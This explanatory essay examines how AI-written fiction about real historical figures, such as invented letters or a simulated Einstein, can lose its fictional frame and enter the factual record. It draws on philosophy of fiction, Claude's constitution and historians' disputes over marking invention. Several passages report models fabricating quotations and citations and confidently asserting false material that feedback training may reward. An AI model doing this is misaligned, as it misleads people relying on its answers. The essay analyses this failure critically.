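# How AI models should write fiction about real historical figures without corrupting the factual record

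## What is being asked for, and how invention can become fact

People often ask AI language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for fiction about someone who really lived, which requires making things up. No source records what Napoleon said over breakfast, so the writer creates an invented quotation, meaning words that an author made up and gave to a real person. In a novel, those words have a fictional frame, which is whatever tells a reader that a text is fiction, such as a title page, the genre, an author's note, a disclaimer or the request that produced it. If the words later turn up on a quotation site or in a student's essay, and people take them for something Napoleon said, they have entered the factual record. That record is made up of the archives, reference works, scholarship and journalism that people and machines consult for what happened, and the web pages that repeat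 them.

Historical novelists have always run this risk, but its scale is larger with language models because one model answers the same sort of request from many people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that a model's way of responding is more like a policy than an individual choice. Models also learn from text that people post online, so one model's invention can end up in the training data of the next.

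### The kinds of request

Five kinds of request cover most of the ground:

- A historical novel: "Write a chapter in which Napoleon plays cards with his jailers on Saint Helena."
- A docudrama: "Write the scene where Nixon tells his family he will resign."
- A speculative biography: "Tell the life of Shakespeare's wife, and guess where the documents run out."
- An imagined letter or diary: "Write the letter Marie Curie might have sent her sister after her second Nobel Prize."
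- A conversation with a simulated figure: "Be Albert Einstein and take questions from my class."

Definitions of the historical novel differ. Lee's *Guide* gives the Historical Novel Society's rule that the author must write at least fifty years after the events, or must not have been alive at the time and so know them only through research. The Walter Scott Prize asks for sixty years, according to Historia, the magazine of the Historical Writers' Association. Historia also mentions an older test from the philosopher György Lukács, who wanted real historical events and at least one real historical character. For this report, the presence of a real character matters more than how long ago the novel is set, because a novel set in 1976 now passes the fifty-year test even though half the people in it may still be alive.

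A docudrama is a scripted dramatization of real events, usually with real names and invented dialogue. Some of the lines may come from transcripts or letters, but a viewer can't tell which by listening.

In speculative biography, as Brien (2015) uses the term in *The facts formed a line of buoys in the sea*, the writer works from the same evidence as any other biographer and conjectures openly where it runs out. Brien contrasts this with fictional biography, which starts from a real life and adds events, plotlines and characters to suit the novelist, and which she counts as historical fiction. One of her examples of speculative biography is the historian Natalie Zemon Davis's life of a sixteenth-century traveller, in which Davis often uses "would have", "may have" and "perhaps" to mark conjecture within the sentences themselves.

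The imagined letter is at the other extreme, because it imitates the kind of document that historians use as evidence. A page of a novel is usually recognizable as fiction because the narrator reports thoughts that no witness could have known. A letter has a date, a greeting and a signature, and if the model writes it well, nothing in the text distinguishes it from a transcription of a real letter in an archive.

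Simulated historical figures are already used in teaching. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) describes Character-LLM, a method for training a model to play one historical figure, and HistoryLens, a tool that lets students talk to such figures in role-play. Requests for this kind of role-play tend to ask for both invention and accuracy. A prompt in *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) calls for an entertaining conversation with Einstein in which every statement fits his documented views. But a sentence can fit Einstein's views without being his, and a student may not notice the difference. It is also hard to check whether a sentence fits. *Chronologic* (2026), which covers types such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s rather than named people, points out that students who ask a model to speak for the past have had no easy way to tell an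 accurate answer from a caricature. If the figure also has a realistic computer-generated face or voice, it is a digital replica, and the invention reaches people as sound or video.

### Three kinds of false quotation

People often lump quotations invented for fiction together with misattributed quotations and quotations that a model fabricates when asked for a real one.

A quotation is misattributed when one person really said or wrote the words but another gets the credit. The best-known researcher of these errors is Gregory F. Sullivan, who runs the website Quote Investigator under the name Garson O'Toole. Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the ten ways O'Toole thinks misquotations and misattributions arise. Readers may credit a sentence to a famous person whose name is printed near it, or to someone whose name resembles the real author's.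 They also credit sayings to some people, above all Mark Twain and Einstein, simply because those people are famous. Some misattributions are deliberate frauds, as when someone credits a dead president with a modern political opinion. But WGBH's *Lincoln Said What* (2017) holds that most were not meant to deceive, and O'Toole, quoted in TeleRead (2017), likewise attributes most of the errors in his book to accidents.

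Fabrication by a model is a different failure, in which the user asks for something real and gets something that does not exist. Models fabricate references as well as quotations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes models attaching real authors' names to titles that nobody published. Fabrications can be hard to spot. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) admitted that AI-made quotations got through the editing of his nonfiction book.

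Fabrication and fiction differ in what the user wanted. Fabrication is a mistake, and a more accurate model should make it less often. But if a user asks for an invented letter from Curie, even a model with perfect knowledge of her correspondence would have to make the letter up. Greater factual accuracy therefore won't reduce the problem of fiction about real people.

The categories do become hard to tell apart once a line circulates without its source. Someone who sees a sentence on a poster with Curie's name under it can't tell whether a novelist wrote it, a model fabricated it or another chemist said it. One of O'Toole's mechanisms is "historical fiction", in which a real person gets the credit for words spoken by a character who portrays them in a film or novel. Another is "ventriloquy", in which an observer studies a prominent person's writings and composes a new statement that sums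 up an idea in them, and people later take the summary for the person's own words. A model simulating Einstein composes statements in much the same way.

### How models learn, and how companies instruct them

Models fabricate partly because of the way developers build them, and the same process determines what happens when a model meets somebody else's fiction.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, cuts it into tokens (short chunks, often a word or part of a word) and trains the model to predict which token comes next. Anthropic's *Model training notice* likens the outcome to a sophisticated autocomplete. The model learns patterns from the text, including grammar, style and basic facts about the world, rather than storing the text like a database. The text can include both novels and newspapers, and the model trains on both in the same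 way. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces fabrication to the objective of next-token prediction, which favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller sets of chosen examples. Anthropic treats it as part of a wider stage called post-training, in which people also rate the model's answers and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. A developer can use this stage to instil a habit, such as adding a short note after an imagined letter, but it can also instil bad habits. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, human feedback may penalize "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-formed answer.

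A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives at the start of a conversation, and it involves no training. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses one to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours, and rewrites it from time to time. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive versions and found that Anthropic had added a long section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics, poems and passages from books. Anthropic could add a rule about invented quotations in the same way. Outsiders might not see it, because Anthropic leaves parts of its prompts unpublished, as Willison also found.

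Businesses that build products on a model write system prompts that their customers often can't read. A museum might instruct a model to play Einstein and never drop the role. The instruction that makes the conversation fiction is then in a prompt the visitor hasn't seen.

### The route from fiction to fact

Leakage occurs when invented material loses its fictional frame and then enters the factual record. The invented letter from Marie Curie to her sister, for example, would normally have to go through six steps to leak, and a model has a different amount of influence over each.

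1. The model writes the letter inside a fictional frame. Often the frame exists only in the request. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) includes the prompt for a game about a time traveller in Vienna in 1936, which declares the whole exchange imaginary and then demands a sober tone and the closest possible adherence to historical fact. Text written to that order looks like history to anyone who hasn't seen the order. The model has more influence here than at any later point. It can give Curie a ringing maxim about science or have her complain about the trains, it can use words that she actually wrote, and it can add a title or a note, or leave out the fake archive number that would make the thing look real.

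2. Somebody copies a passage and leaves the frame behind. This need not involve bad faith, since people copy the part they like. The model has no say at this point, but its earlier choices still count. A disclaimer at the foot of the answer stays there when someone lifts a paragraph from the middle, whereas a "perhaps" inside the sentence travels with it until somebody trims the sentence.

3. Someone attaches a name. An imagined letter comes with its signature, so this step is already complete. In a novel the model could give the best line to an invented character, though that is weak protection when a famous name on the same page can capture the line anyway.

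4. Someone cites the line as genuine, perhaps in a speech or a newspaper column. Models come back into play here, because people ask them to find quotations and to polish drafts that contain them. A model can ask where the line comes from, or search for the letter in an edition of Curie's correspondence and report that it isn't there. It can also tidy the punctuation and pass the line along.

5. Reference pages and search results repeat it. Russell Sage College's *Quashed Quotatoes* describes how rapid copying of a false quotation online seems to verify the original error. Search doesn't necessarily help, and O'Toole, in a passage that Mr Porter reproduces, complains of link after link to sites with faulty information and repetitive text. A model that answers from search results can treat ten copies as ten confirmations, or it can look for the earliest dated source and notice that there is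 none before last spring.

6. A later model trains on the copies. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, with web pages gathered as late as July 2026 and reference and document-sharing sites among the sources. The earlier model can do nothing about this. The developer can, by choosing and filtering sources and by removing duplicates, although it is easier to remove a hundred copies of one page than one short quotation scattered over a hundred different pages.

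Anthropic's summary also lists conversations that users have agreed to share and text that other models generated, so a letter could pass from a chat into training data without anyone publishing it. The fictional frame may be more likely to survive in that case, since the request and the letter are in the same conversation.

Most invented letters presumably never get past the first step. Some leaks have been documented, but the steps describe only how a leak can happen, not how often it does.

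### Three positions and the questions that divide them

One position is that a model should write this fiction freely, as human novelists do, and leave the checking to whoever wants to cite it. A second is that the model should write the fiction but label the invention. The label can be general, stating only that the work contains invention, or specific, identifying a particular invented detail and giving the fact where it is known. The third is that the model should limit what it invents, for example by declining to invent speech for certain people. AI companies have already set some rules of this kind.

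Much of the disagreement depends on four questions. The first is whether invented words spread beyond the fiction to places where people rely on them. If hardly any do, labels and refusals spoil a good deal of fiction for little benefit. The second is whether labels stop readers from believing the invention. The case for labelling depends on this, and if readers remember the scene but forget the label, the other two positions both become stronger. The third is whether labels work when a model trains on the text. A model might learn from a labelled letter that the letter is fictional, or it might learn only the letter's contents, so a label that works on people may not work in training. The fourth is how the law applies, since it treats the living and the dead differently and may decide some requests however rarely invented words spread.

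## The case for writing such fiction freely

People who think a model should write this fiction freely compare the model to a novelist. A novelist who has Napoleon complain about the coffee on Saint Helena isn't claiming that he did, because her readers know they are reading fiction. A reader who wants to use the complaint in a history essay has to check it first. On this view, a model that writes the same scene on request is doing the same thing and needs no special rules.

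### Pretending to assert

The philosopher John Searle worked out an influential defence of the idea that a novelist's sentences don't tell anyone anything. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares two passages. One is a New York Times report from December 1972, in which Eileen Shanahan wrote that a group of officials had rejected a tax idea of President Nixon's. The other is the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary senses, but Shanahan is making an assertion, and Searle thinks that anyone who asserts something comes under four rules:

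- She commits herself to its being true.
- She must be in a position to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not be obviously true already to both her and her audience.
- She commits herself to believing it.

If Shanahan breaks one of these rules, readers can complain that she was wrong, had no grounds for her claim, lied, or told them what they already knew. Nobody can make those complaints about Murdoch. Such a lieutenant may have existed, and she may have evidence about him, but she never undertook to have any.

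Searle then argues that Murdoch is pretending to assert. A man can pretend to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service or to play charades, and he deceives people only in the first case. Murdoch's pretence is like the charades. She and her readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean, whereas a liar breaks rules that still apply. Searle rejects the alternative view that storytelling is a separate kind of act, alongside asserting, asking and promising. What a speaker does with a sentence depends on what the sentence means, so if novelists did something entirely different with theirs, the words would need different meanings and readers would have to learn the language again.

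Searle concludes that the author's intention is what makes a text fiction, since nobody can pretend without meaning to. He also concludes that nothing in the text can identify it as fiction, because a novelist writes the same sort of sentences as a reporter.

One problem with this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) notes, is that mimics and ironists also pretend to assert things without writing fiction. Many philosophers now explain fiction in terms of its audience instead. For Kendall Walton, a text is fiction if its function is to be a prop in a game of make-believe, like a tree stump for children who have agreed that stumps are bears.

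Searle's test is also awkward to apply to a language model, because philosophers disagree about whether a model has intentions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) set out the main objections to the claim that chatbots can assert anything. One is that assertion requires a capacity for belief and intention, which chatbots may lack. Another is that nobody can penalize a chatbot for a false statement, since losing credibility isn't bad for it. They themselves settle on a halfway category they call proto-assertion. If a model can't assert, it can't lie, but it also can't pretend in Searle's sense.

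For requested fiction, the account of fiction as pretence can easily be repaired by using the intention of the person who asked. A user who wants a story about Napoleon supplies all the pretence the account needs. But the same invented letter from Marie Curie is then fiction when a novelist requests it and a forgery when the user plans to sell it to a collector, and the model may receive identical requests in both cases.

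### Real names in invented scenes

Murdoch's lieutenant never existed, so she only pretends to refer to him, and by doing so she creates a fictional character. Searle accepts that novels also contain real references, and says that the Napoleon of *War and Peace* is the real Napoleon. He works out which parts of a novel the author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle has made a mistake if Sherlock Holmes goes from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route, but not if Dr Watson never existed.

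The test gives sensible results for the Curie letter. A wrong year for her second Nobel Prize is a mistake, and a complaint about a train journey she never took is invention. But the results depend on what Searle calls a contract between author and reader about how far the conventions of fiction reach, and a reader who doesn't know the contract can't tell which sentences are meant as fact. Searle also doesn't address another problem, which is who the invented words belong to. They belong to an invented character when the author only pretends to refer to someone, but the letter refers to a real person, so the complaint about the train can only be attributed to Marie Curie.

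David Lewis approached the matter from the other end, by asking what makes a statement true in a story. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treats a sentence such as "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". He then explains the longer sentence through possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. Take all the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and keep the ones that differ least from ours. Whatever is true in those worlds is true in the story. (In another version, Lewis measures the difference from the world as the story's original community believed it to be.)

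Suppose a novel has Napoleon cheat at cards on Saint Helena and never mentions where he was born. In the possible worlds most like ours where the novel is a true report, he cheats because that is in the novel, and he was born in Corsica because nothing in the novel requires his birthplace to differ from the real one. Both statements are therefore true in the novel in the same way, although only the one about his birthplace is supported by anything outside it.

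On this account, leakage happens when someone drops the words "in the novel". Lewis allows that people often leave those words unspoken, which does no harm with Holmes because people know he is fictional. But dropping them from "In the novel, Curie hated the Academy" leaves a biographical claim about a real woman that may be false.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes storytelling as a game in which the teller pretends to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it. When there is also an understanding that the story will stay close to the facts, a reader can really learn from it. But he warns that fiction can also spread error, because the author may be mistaken or may exploit that understanding, and because people with enough misleading evidence will believe some falsehoods as soon as they hear them. For example, a reader who has met dozens of witty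 sayings under Einstein's name, some of them spurious, is ready to believe an invented one.

### Sincere and performative assertion in Claude's constitution

Anthropic wants honesty to be almost an absolute rule for Claude, and the constitution rules out even white lies about unwanted presents. If this rule applied to every sentence Claude writes, it would also rule out the Curie letter. Anthropic avoids this by distinguishing sincere assertions, which Claude puts forward as true in its own voice, from performative ones, which it does not. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes performative assertion as playing devil's advocate or another character, and lists it among the few exceptions in a personal code that otherwise treats honesty as binding.

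The constitution has a similar rule for answers given inside a framework. A passage that thezvi quotes allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, provided that the presumption is clear from context. This is stricter than Searle's test in one respect, because Searle requires only the novelist's private intention, while the constitution requires this to be clear to someone else, presumably the person reading the answer.

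A museum visitor talking to a simulated Einstein is a harder case than a novelist asking for a scene. A business that builds on Claude may give it a persona, but may not have it supply false information that could deceive the user. When the visitor asks Einstein about his violin, the answer is part of the performance. But if she asks whether the real Einstein made a remark she has just heard, because she wants to put it in her essay, her question is sincere, and a reply in character would be hard to defend as performative.

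The honesty rules leave the model free to invent when it gets an ordinary request for fiction, but they don't settle everything. In the tarot passage, Anthropic adds that Claude should take care with questions about alternative medicine, mostly because of concerns about harm rather than honesty. The same distinction applies to invented quotations. A model that writes Curie's letter for someone who asked for it has deceived nobody, and the risk that the letter may later mislead a stranger is a question about harm.

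### What invention is for

The novelist Hilary Mantel, who wrote *Wolf Hall* and other novels about Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell, defended historical fiction in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2017. In her fourth lecture, *Can these bones live?*, Mantel (2017) says that historical fiction should free the past from the archives and give it a body. She means this partly in a physical sense, and wants to know how a riding coat settles when its wearer mounts a horse and what colour the mud is. But her main claim is that only fiction can put readers, who know what happened next, beside a character who doesn't know and is still choosing, with poor information and a map he can barely read.

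Fiction about real people requires invention because the sources are incomplete. Mantel says that when sources conflict or are missing, a historian can state the problem and stop there, but a novelist sometimes has to go beyond the evidence. Most of what she invents is people's thoughts. In an interview in History Revealed's *Wolf Hall*, she says the novelist works on intention and motive, since the record often shows what people did but not why. Other novelists invent because the record left out whole groups of people. Staffordshire University's *History as a text* (2017) cites Toni Morrison on the legacy of slavery and E. L. Doctorow on people whom official history ignored.

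A stronger version of the argument is that fiction can help readers with facts. Bangor University's *'Facts are not truth'* (2017) holds that novelists sometimes make things up about the past to sharpen readers' ability to tell fact from fiction. Invention may well have that effect on a reader who finishes a novel and wonders how much of it happened, but it is less likely to help someone who sees one sentence of the novel on a poster.

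Mantel defends invention only where it doesn't contradict known facts, and her advice to novelists is "don't lie". She criticises the television series *The Tudors*, whose writers merged Henry VIII's two sisters into one and married her to an invented king of Portugal. This removed the Scottish marriage that produced James V, the father of Mary, Queen of Scots. In Mantel's own novel about the French Revolution, none of the three main characters is at the fall of the Bastille, because none of the real men was there, though one had meant to be and turned up late.

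A model could follow Mantel's rule, and its fiction would probably improve, but the rule protects the factual record less than it seems to. It keeps out errors that anyone with a reference book could catch, such as one about the king of Portugal. It still lets the writer invent a private remark from Cromwell to his wife, which nobody can catch because no source contradicts it.

She also says that a novel can't do everything, and she trusts puzzled readers to consult other sources. That is a good answer as long as those sources are accurate.

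Writers and teachers would lose useful help if models refused to write fiction about real people. A novelist writing about Cromwell needs him to speak, and quotations from his surviving letters won't provide the dialogue for a dinner scene. A teacher who wants a class to interview Einstein needs answers to questions that nobody asked him. Satirists would probably lose most, since their jokes often depend on a named politician saying aloud what he would never admit. Changing the name is a poor substitute. Lewis imagines an insider's exposé with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague", whom readers would easily recognize. In the constitution, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and lists creative and educational value among the benefits to weigh. Anthropic also tells Claude to consider how much difference its help makes, and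 a user whom one model refuses can still write the piece unaided or ask another model.

### When the frame comes off

All of this assumes that the reader knows the text is fiction, which is a fragile assumption. On Searle's account, nothing in the words themselves identifies them as fiction, so the reader has to learn it from the context, and anyone who copies the words can leave out that context. Searle remarks that fiction would look like plain lying to someone who didn't understand its conventions. A person who finds Curie's letter on a web page may understand those conventions but have no reason to think they apply.

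Defenders of free writing reply that the responsibility lies with whoever removed the fictional frame. Searle's rules support them. When the model writes the letter for a user who asked for fiction, nobody has asserted anything about Curie. The first person to assert something is whoever posts the letter as genuine. That person takes on the commitments the novelist avoided, including the commitment to have evidence, and breaks that rule even by honestly mistaking the letter for a real one. In the constitution, Anthropic likewise treats harm that occurs through a third party's free choice as generally less serious than harm done directly. In a passage thezvi quotes, it compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

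This argument is convincing about forgers but weaker when the fictional frame disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. One person posts the letter with a note, another takes a screenshot that cuts off the note, and a program copies the caption into a list of quotations. Each has done very little, and the program can't be blamed at all. The locksmith comparison also doesn't fully clear the teacher, because Anthropic adds that both locksmiths may have behaved wrongly in some sense. Anthropic also weighs how many people are affected, and one model writes such letters for a great many users.

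*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) helps in thinking about the later reader because it argues that the same act can be honest towards one person and dishonest towards another. In its example, Moritz tells two friends to meet at 16.15. One knows that he means 16.30 and that the earlier time is for the other, who is always late. Moritz is honest with the first friend and dishonest with the second. Someone who invents a letter for a story, unlike Moritz, doesn't want to fool anyone. But the paper also holds that honest speech depends partly on what the speaker has reason to believe about whether the listener will rely on it. If that concern extends to people outside the conversation, it matters whether the model could have foreseen them. A signed letter with a date and an archive number might fool someone, though a breakfast scene in chapter nine is unlikely to.

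Even if the person who posts the letter is wholly to blame, a model can help prevent the harm by leaving out the archive number, and in most stories the user would lose nothing. A supporter of free writing could accept this omission without accepting labels or refusals.

How far the reply holds depends on empirical facts. One is what share of the invented lines in openly fictional works are later quoted as real. A researcher could estimate this by taking novels whose authors have said which lines they made up, then searching for those lines on quotation sites and in the press. Another is who first presents the lines as real. If most cases trace back to people who set out to deceive, restricting models would achieve little, because those people could have made up their own quotations. If most trace back to careless copying, the author's choices matter more, because a different choice might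 have prevented the error. It would also help to know whether invented letters and maxims are quoted as real more often than dialogue in a scene. If they are, the case for writing freely could hold for novels but not for imitation documents.

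## The case for marking what is invented: historians' norms

Historians have usually held that an author may go beyond the sources, and often has to, as long as a reader can tell where the sources stop. They expect more of the writer than defenders of free writing, who leave later readers to check what they quote. A model that followed the historians' norm wouldn't have to refuse to write a letter from Marie Curie, but it would make clear that the letter was invented, so that readers who cared could find out. Historians have nevertheless argued for decades over how clear the marking has to be and where in a book it belongs.

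### Thucydides on his speeches

In the fifth century BC, the Athenian Thucydides filled his history of the war between Athens and Sparta with long speeches, though he had no transcripts. He explains his method in *On the writing of history*, a passage from the first book. He had heard some of the speeches himself and got others from various informants, and it was hard to remember any of them word for word. So he gave the speakers the words he thought each occasion "demanded of them", while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they really said.

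Those two standards can conflict. A general may have said something foolish when the occasion demanded something clever. The difficulty appears in more than one translation. CAMWS, an association of American classicists, presents Rex Warner's 1954 translation beside Richard Crawley's nineteenth-century one. In both, the main task is to compose the speech the occasion demanded, and fidelity to the general sense of what was said is a condition on that task.

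Thucydides gives his readers only a general label. He tells them that the wording of every speech is at least partly his, but not which speeches he heard, who told him about the others, or which arguments the speakers really used. The label is also far from some of the speeches it covers. It comes in chapter 22 of the first book, while the most famous speech, Pericles's funeral oration for the Athenian dead, is in the second, and anthologies often print the oration alone.

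In book 1, chapter 22 of his history, Thucydides tells readers that he could not report speeches word for word, so he had speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what was actually said. A model that plays Einstein and keeps every answer consistent with his documented views uses nearly the same method, but usually without telling the reader.

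### What the American Historical Association asks

Modern historians have stricter rules. The American Historical Association, the main professional body for historians in the United States, holds in its *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) that historians "do not fabricate evidence". One reason it gives is that an undetected counterfeit ruins both the forger's argument and all later scholarship that relies on it. Historians should therefore note any change they make to a source, and provide notes and a bibliography that let others retrace their steps and spot the gaps. The Association also expects them to be as interested in the limits of their arguments as in winning them. These rules allow conjecture if it isn't presented as evidence.

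The Association says little about quotation. Its section on plagiarism advises researchers to distinguish scrupulously between exact quotation and paraphrase when taking notes. Inventing a quotation is the reverse of plagiarism, because the writer attributes his own words to someone else. If he presents the quotation as genuine, he breaks the rule against fabricating evidence. The Association holds films and exhibitions to a looser standard because they have no room for footnotes, and asks only that their makers try hard to credit the scholarship they used.

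In 2025 the American Historical Association added principles on AI in teaching, while a separate committee works on research and publication. The Association (2025) warns teachers that models regularly make up sources and quotations, and it objects to chatbots that simulate conversations with historical figures. It calls their output "fabrications" and worries that such tools make the past seem fully knowable, when a good history class teaches students to work with gaps and silences. Even a perfect label wouldn't answer this objection. A simulated Curie has a reply to every question, so a student who knows that all the replies are invented may still conclude that historians know far more about her than they do.

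Under the committee's model policy, students may use an AI-made historical image in a paper if they label it clearly and explain how they made it, but they shouldn't share it outside the classroom. The limit on sharing suggests some doubt that the label would stay with the image. The policy has no similar rule for invented letters or interviews. Elsewhere, the committee rejects blanket bans and expects classroom role-play to become more valuable. A teacher who wants her class to question a simulated Einstein will find a warning in the committee's principles but no rule that covers the exercise.

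### Ways to mark an invention

Shakespeare's will of 1616 left his wife, Anne Hathaway, his second-best bed. No source records how she took the news. A writer who wants her to laugh can mark the laugh in at least five ways:

- Conditional verbs: "Anne may have laughed when she heard about the bed."
- An author's note: "The will is real. Anne's laughter, and her conversation with the lawyer, are mine."
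- Notes that separate source from conjecture: "For the bed, see the will. For the laugh there is no source."
- Typography: the words of the will in italics, and the rest of the scene in ordinary type.
- A declared imaginary narrator: "I was the maid who brought her the news, though the author made me up."

Some writers disclose what they invented more openly than others. The historian Simon Schama opened *Dead Certainties* (1991) with a soldier's account of the battle of Quebec, and admitted only in an afterword that he had invented it. A reader who stops before the afterword could take it for an eyewitness report. Saidiya Hartman's *Wayward Lives, Beautiful Experiments* (2019), about young Black women in early twentieth-century American cities, puts the voices of what she calls the chorus in italics and explains this in a note on method at the front.

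### "Perhaps" and "must have"

The best-known quarrel over conditional verbs concerns *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1983) by Natalie Zemon Davis. Martin Guerre was a sixteenth-century French peasant who left his village and his wife, Bertrande de Rols. Eight years later a man named Arnaud du Tilh arrived, claimed to be Martin, and lived with Bertrande for more than three years. He had almost convinced a court in Toulouse when the real Martin appeared. Davis had worked on a film of the story, and she wrote the book partly because the film left no room for a historian's "perhapses" and "may-have-beens". She told readers that the book was "in part my invention", though "held tightly in check by the voices of the past".

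Jean de Coras, a judge in the case who published the main account of it, thought Arnaud had fooled Bertrande. Davis thought she knew. *The Refashioning of Martin Guerre* (Finlay, 1988) attacks Davis's reading and quotes the passage in which she introduces it. Davis writes that Bertrande "perhaps" didn't know at the very first, that she "does not seem" a woman so easily fooled, and that by the time she took Arnaud to bed she "must have realized the difference". In the next sentence, Davis no longer expresses any doubt that Bertrande knew, and states that she helped him become her husband, by explicit or tacit agreement. "Must have" is especially misleading because it states a conclusion but can be read as a hedge.

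Finlay accepted "perhaps" as normal practice, but he argued that speculation should give way to the documents, and that apparently none of the 180 witnesses had ever called Bertrande an accomplice. Where, he asked, "does reconstruction stop and invention begin?"

Davis (1988), in *On the Lame*, replied that she had hoped readers would ask this question, and gave four grounds for her view. Arnaud greeted villagers by name and knew about their pasts when he first met them, which suggests that someone had coached him. His build was quite different from Martin's. Bertrande's behaviour before she joined the case against him pointed to collusion, as did her testimony at Toulouse, which helped him persuade the court. This evidence is all indirect, but the full depositions haven't survived, so Finlay's argument from silence rests mostly on what two short printed accounts leave out.

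Davis conceded more about the marking. She had wanted people to be able to read the book in one sitting, like a detective story, and had put the evidence for the imposture in the notes, where she only occasionally weighed it. Only a patient reader was likely to find it there. Still, Finlay could challenge her account in detail because she had published the preface and notes with it, while a critic of the film had much less to work with.

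Her reply also contains an invented quotation. To illustrate how a wife might coach an impostor without admitting it to herself, Davis has someone remind "Martin" that Catherine Boeri "brought us the drink on our wedding night". She presents the line as hypothetical, and a footnote adds that the testimony of the villagers Arnaud greeted is lost. The labeling is careful, but Boeri was a real person who figured in the trial, and anyone who copied the line without its context would have a convincing piece of sixteenth-century dialogue.

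### An imaginary narrator in a presidential biography

Edmund Morris had won a Pulitzer Prize for a life of Theodore Roosevelt when he became Ronald Reagan's official biographer in 1985. He sat in on meetings and interviewed the president regularly, but found his conversation banal and at times despaired of finishing. The resulting biography, *Dutch* (1999), has a fictional narrator. According to Publishers Weekly's *Edmund Morris Writer Behind the Throne* (1999), this man was born in 1912 and meets Reagan in 1926, whereas Morris was born in Kenya in 1940. In the later chapters, Morris merges the narrator's life with his own, so his real observations of the White House follow the imaginary ones without a break.

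In the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Biographer Makes Himself Historical Figure--Literally*, Morris explained that he wanted to describe Reagan's first seventy years as closely as he had been able to describe the presidency. He gave the narrator a son, Gavin, who conveys what many students felt about Reagan in the 1960s, and wrote footnotes documenting these invented characters' lives.

An imaginary narrator can be a clear way of marking fiction. The Los Angeles Times review *To Tell the Truth* pointed out that historical novelists use one all the time, and argued that a biographer could too if readers could recognize which parts were invented. In Morris's *Dutch*, they often couldn't. The footnotes, where a suspicious reader would look to find out what was true, made this worse by citing real and nonexistent archival papers in the same way. A model asked for a mock biography "with references"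 could easily mix real and invented sources like this.

Kate Masur, writing for the American Historical Association (1999), reported that the dust jacket and press coverage of *Dutch* explained its mixture of fact and invention, but nothing in the text did. The historian Joyce Appleby noted that libraries often throw dust jackets away, and asked how readers would learn about the inventions in ten years.

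A reviewer for the Heritage Foundation noticed another problem with Morris's *Dutch*. Once readers know that Morris made up conversations, letters and footnotes, they start to wonder whether the Oval Office conversations that seem real are invented too. Morris saw parts of Reagan's presidency that few other writers did, and by leaving his inventions unmarked he made his true testimony less useful.

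Historians criticized *Dutch* fiercely, but many didn't object to the method itself. John Demos, who hadn't yet read the book, told the American Historical Association that he was not opposed to crossing into fiction, but he insisted on the rule "be as clear as possible to your reader about what you're doing". Kathryn Kish Sklar was stricter. She said historians' hard work to recover evidence would be in vain if the rules let them invent it. Masur found that few historians would defend publishing the book without an explanation, though many would not reject the technique out of hand. This is close to the view that a model should write the fiction and label it.

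### A novel that claimed too much

Kate Grenville's *The Secret River* (2005) is very clearly fiction by the usual standards, since it is a novel and Grenville changed the names. Its hero, William Thornhill, loosely modelled on her ancestor Solomon Wiseman, is a convict who takes land on the Hawkesbury River in New South Wales and eventually joins in a massacre of Aboriginal people. The trouble came from a radio interview, quoted in Lang's *Going Against the Flow* (2014), in which Grenville pictured historians fighting over the details of frontier violence while a novelist looked down from a stepladder and offered an understanding of what it was actually like.

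Some historians took this as a claim that fiction does their job better. In *The History Question*, Clendinnen (2006) argued that history, myth and fiction differ in important ways, and criticized Grenville's novel at length. She flinched at "what looked like opportunistic transpositions and elisions" (quoted in Joubail 2015, *Comfort History*). Her deeper objection was to empathy as a method. Grenville had asked herself what she would have done in a settler's place. According to McLeod (2007), Clendinnen answered that Grenville would have been a different person there, because people then thought differently, and that such insights are "untestable" anyway.

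Grenville denied ever calling the book history. In a reply that Joubail quotes, she listed what she had taken from the record. Thornhill's first meeting with Aboriginal people on the Hawkesbury adapts an incident involving Arthur Phillip, the first governor. The proclamation that lets settlers shoot Aboriginal people copies Governor Macquarie's of 1816 word for word. The massacre draws on eyewitness accounts of killings at Waterloo Creek in 1838. Some of the dialogue comes from what historical people said.

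This is a good specific label, but it appeared in an essay two years after the novel. A reader of the novel alone can't tell that the meeting happened to a governor or that the proclamation is genuine. The second confusion is the reverse of leakage, because a reader may take real words for invented ones. It mattered in Australia, where conservative critics were then trying to discredit a generation of research on frontier violence, as The Conversation's *On the frontier* recounts. Anyone inclined to doubt the proclamation could dismiss it as the novelist's invention.

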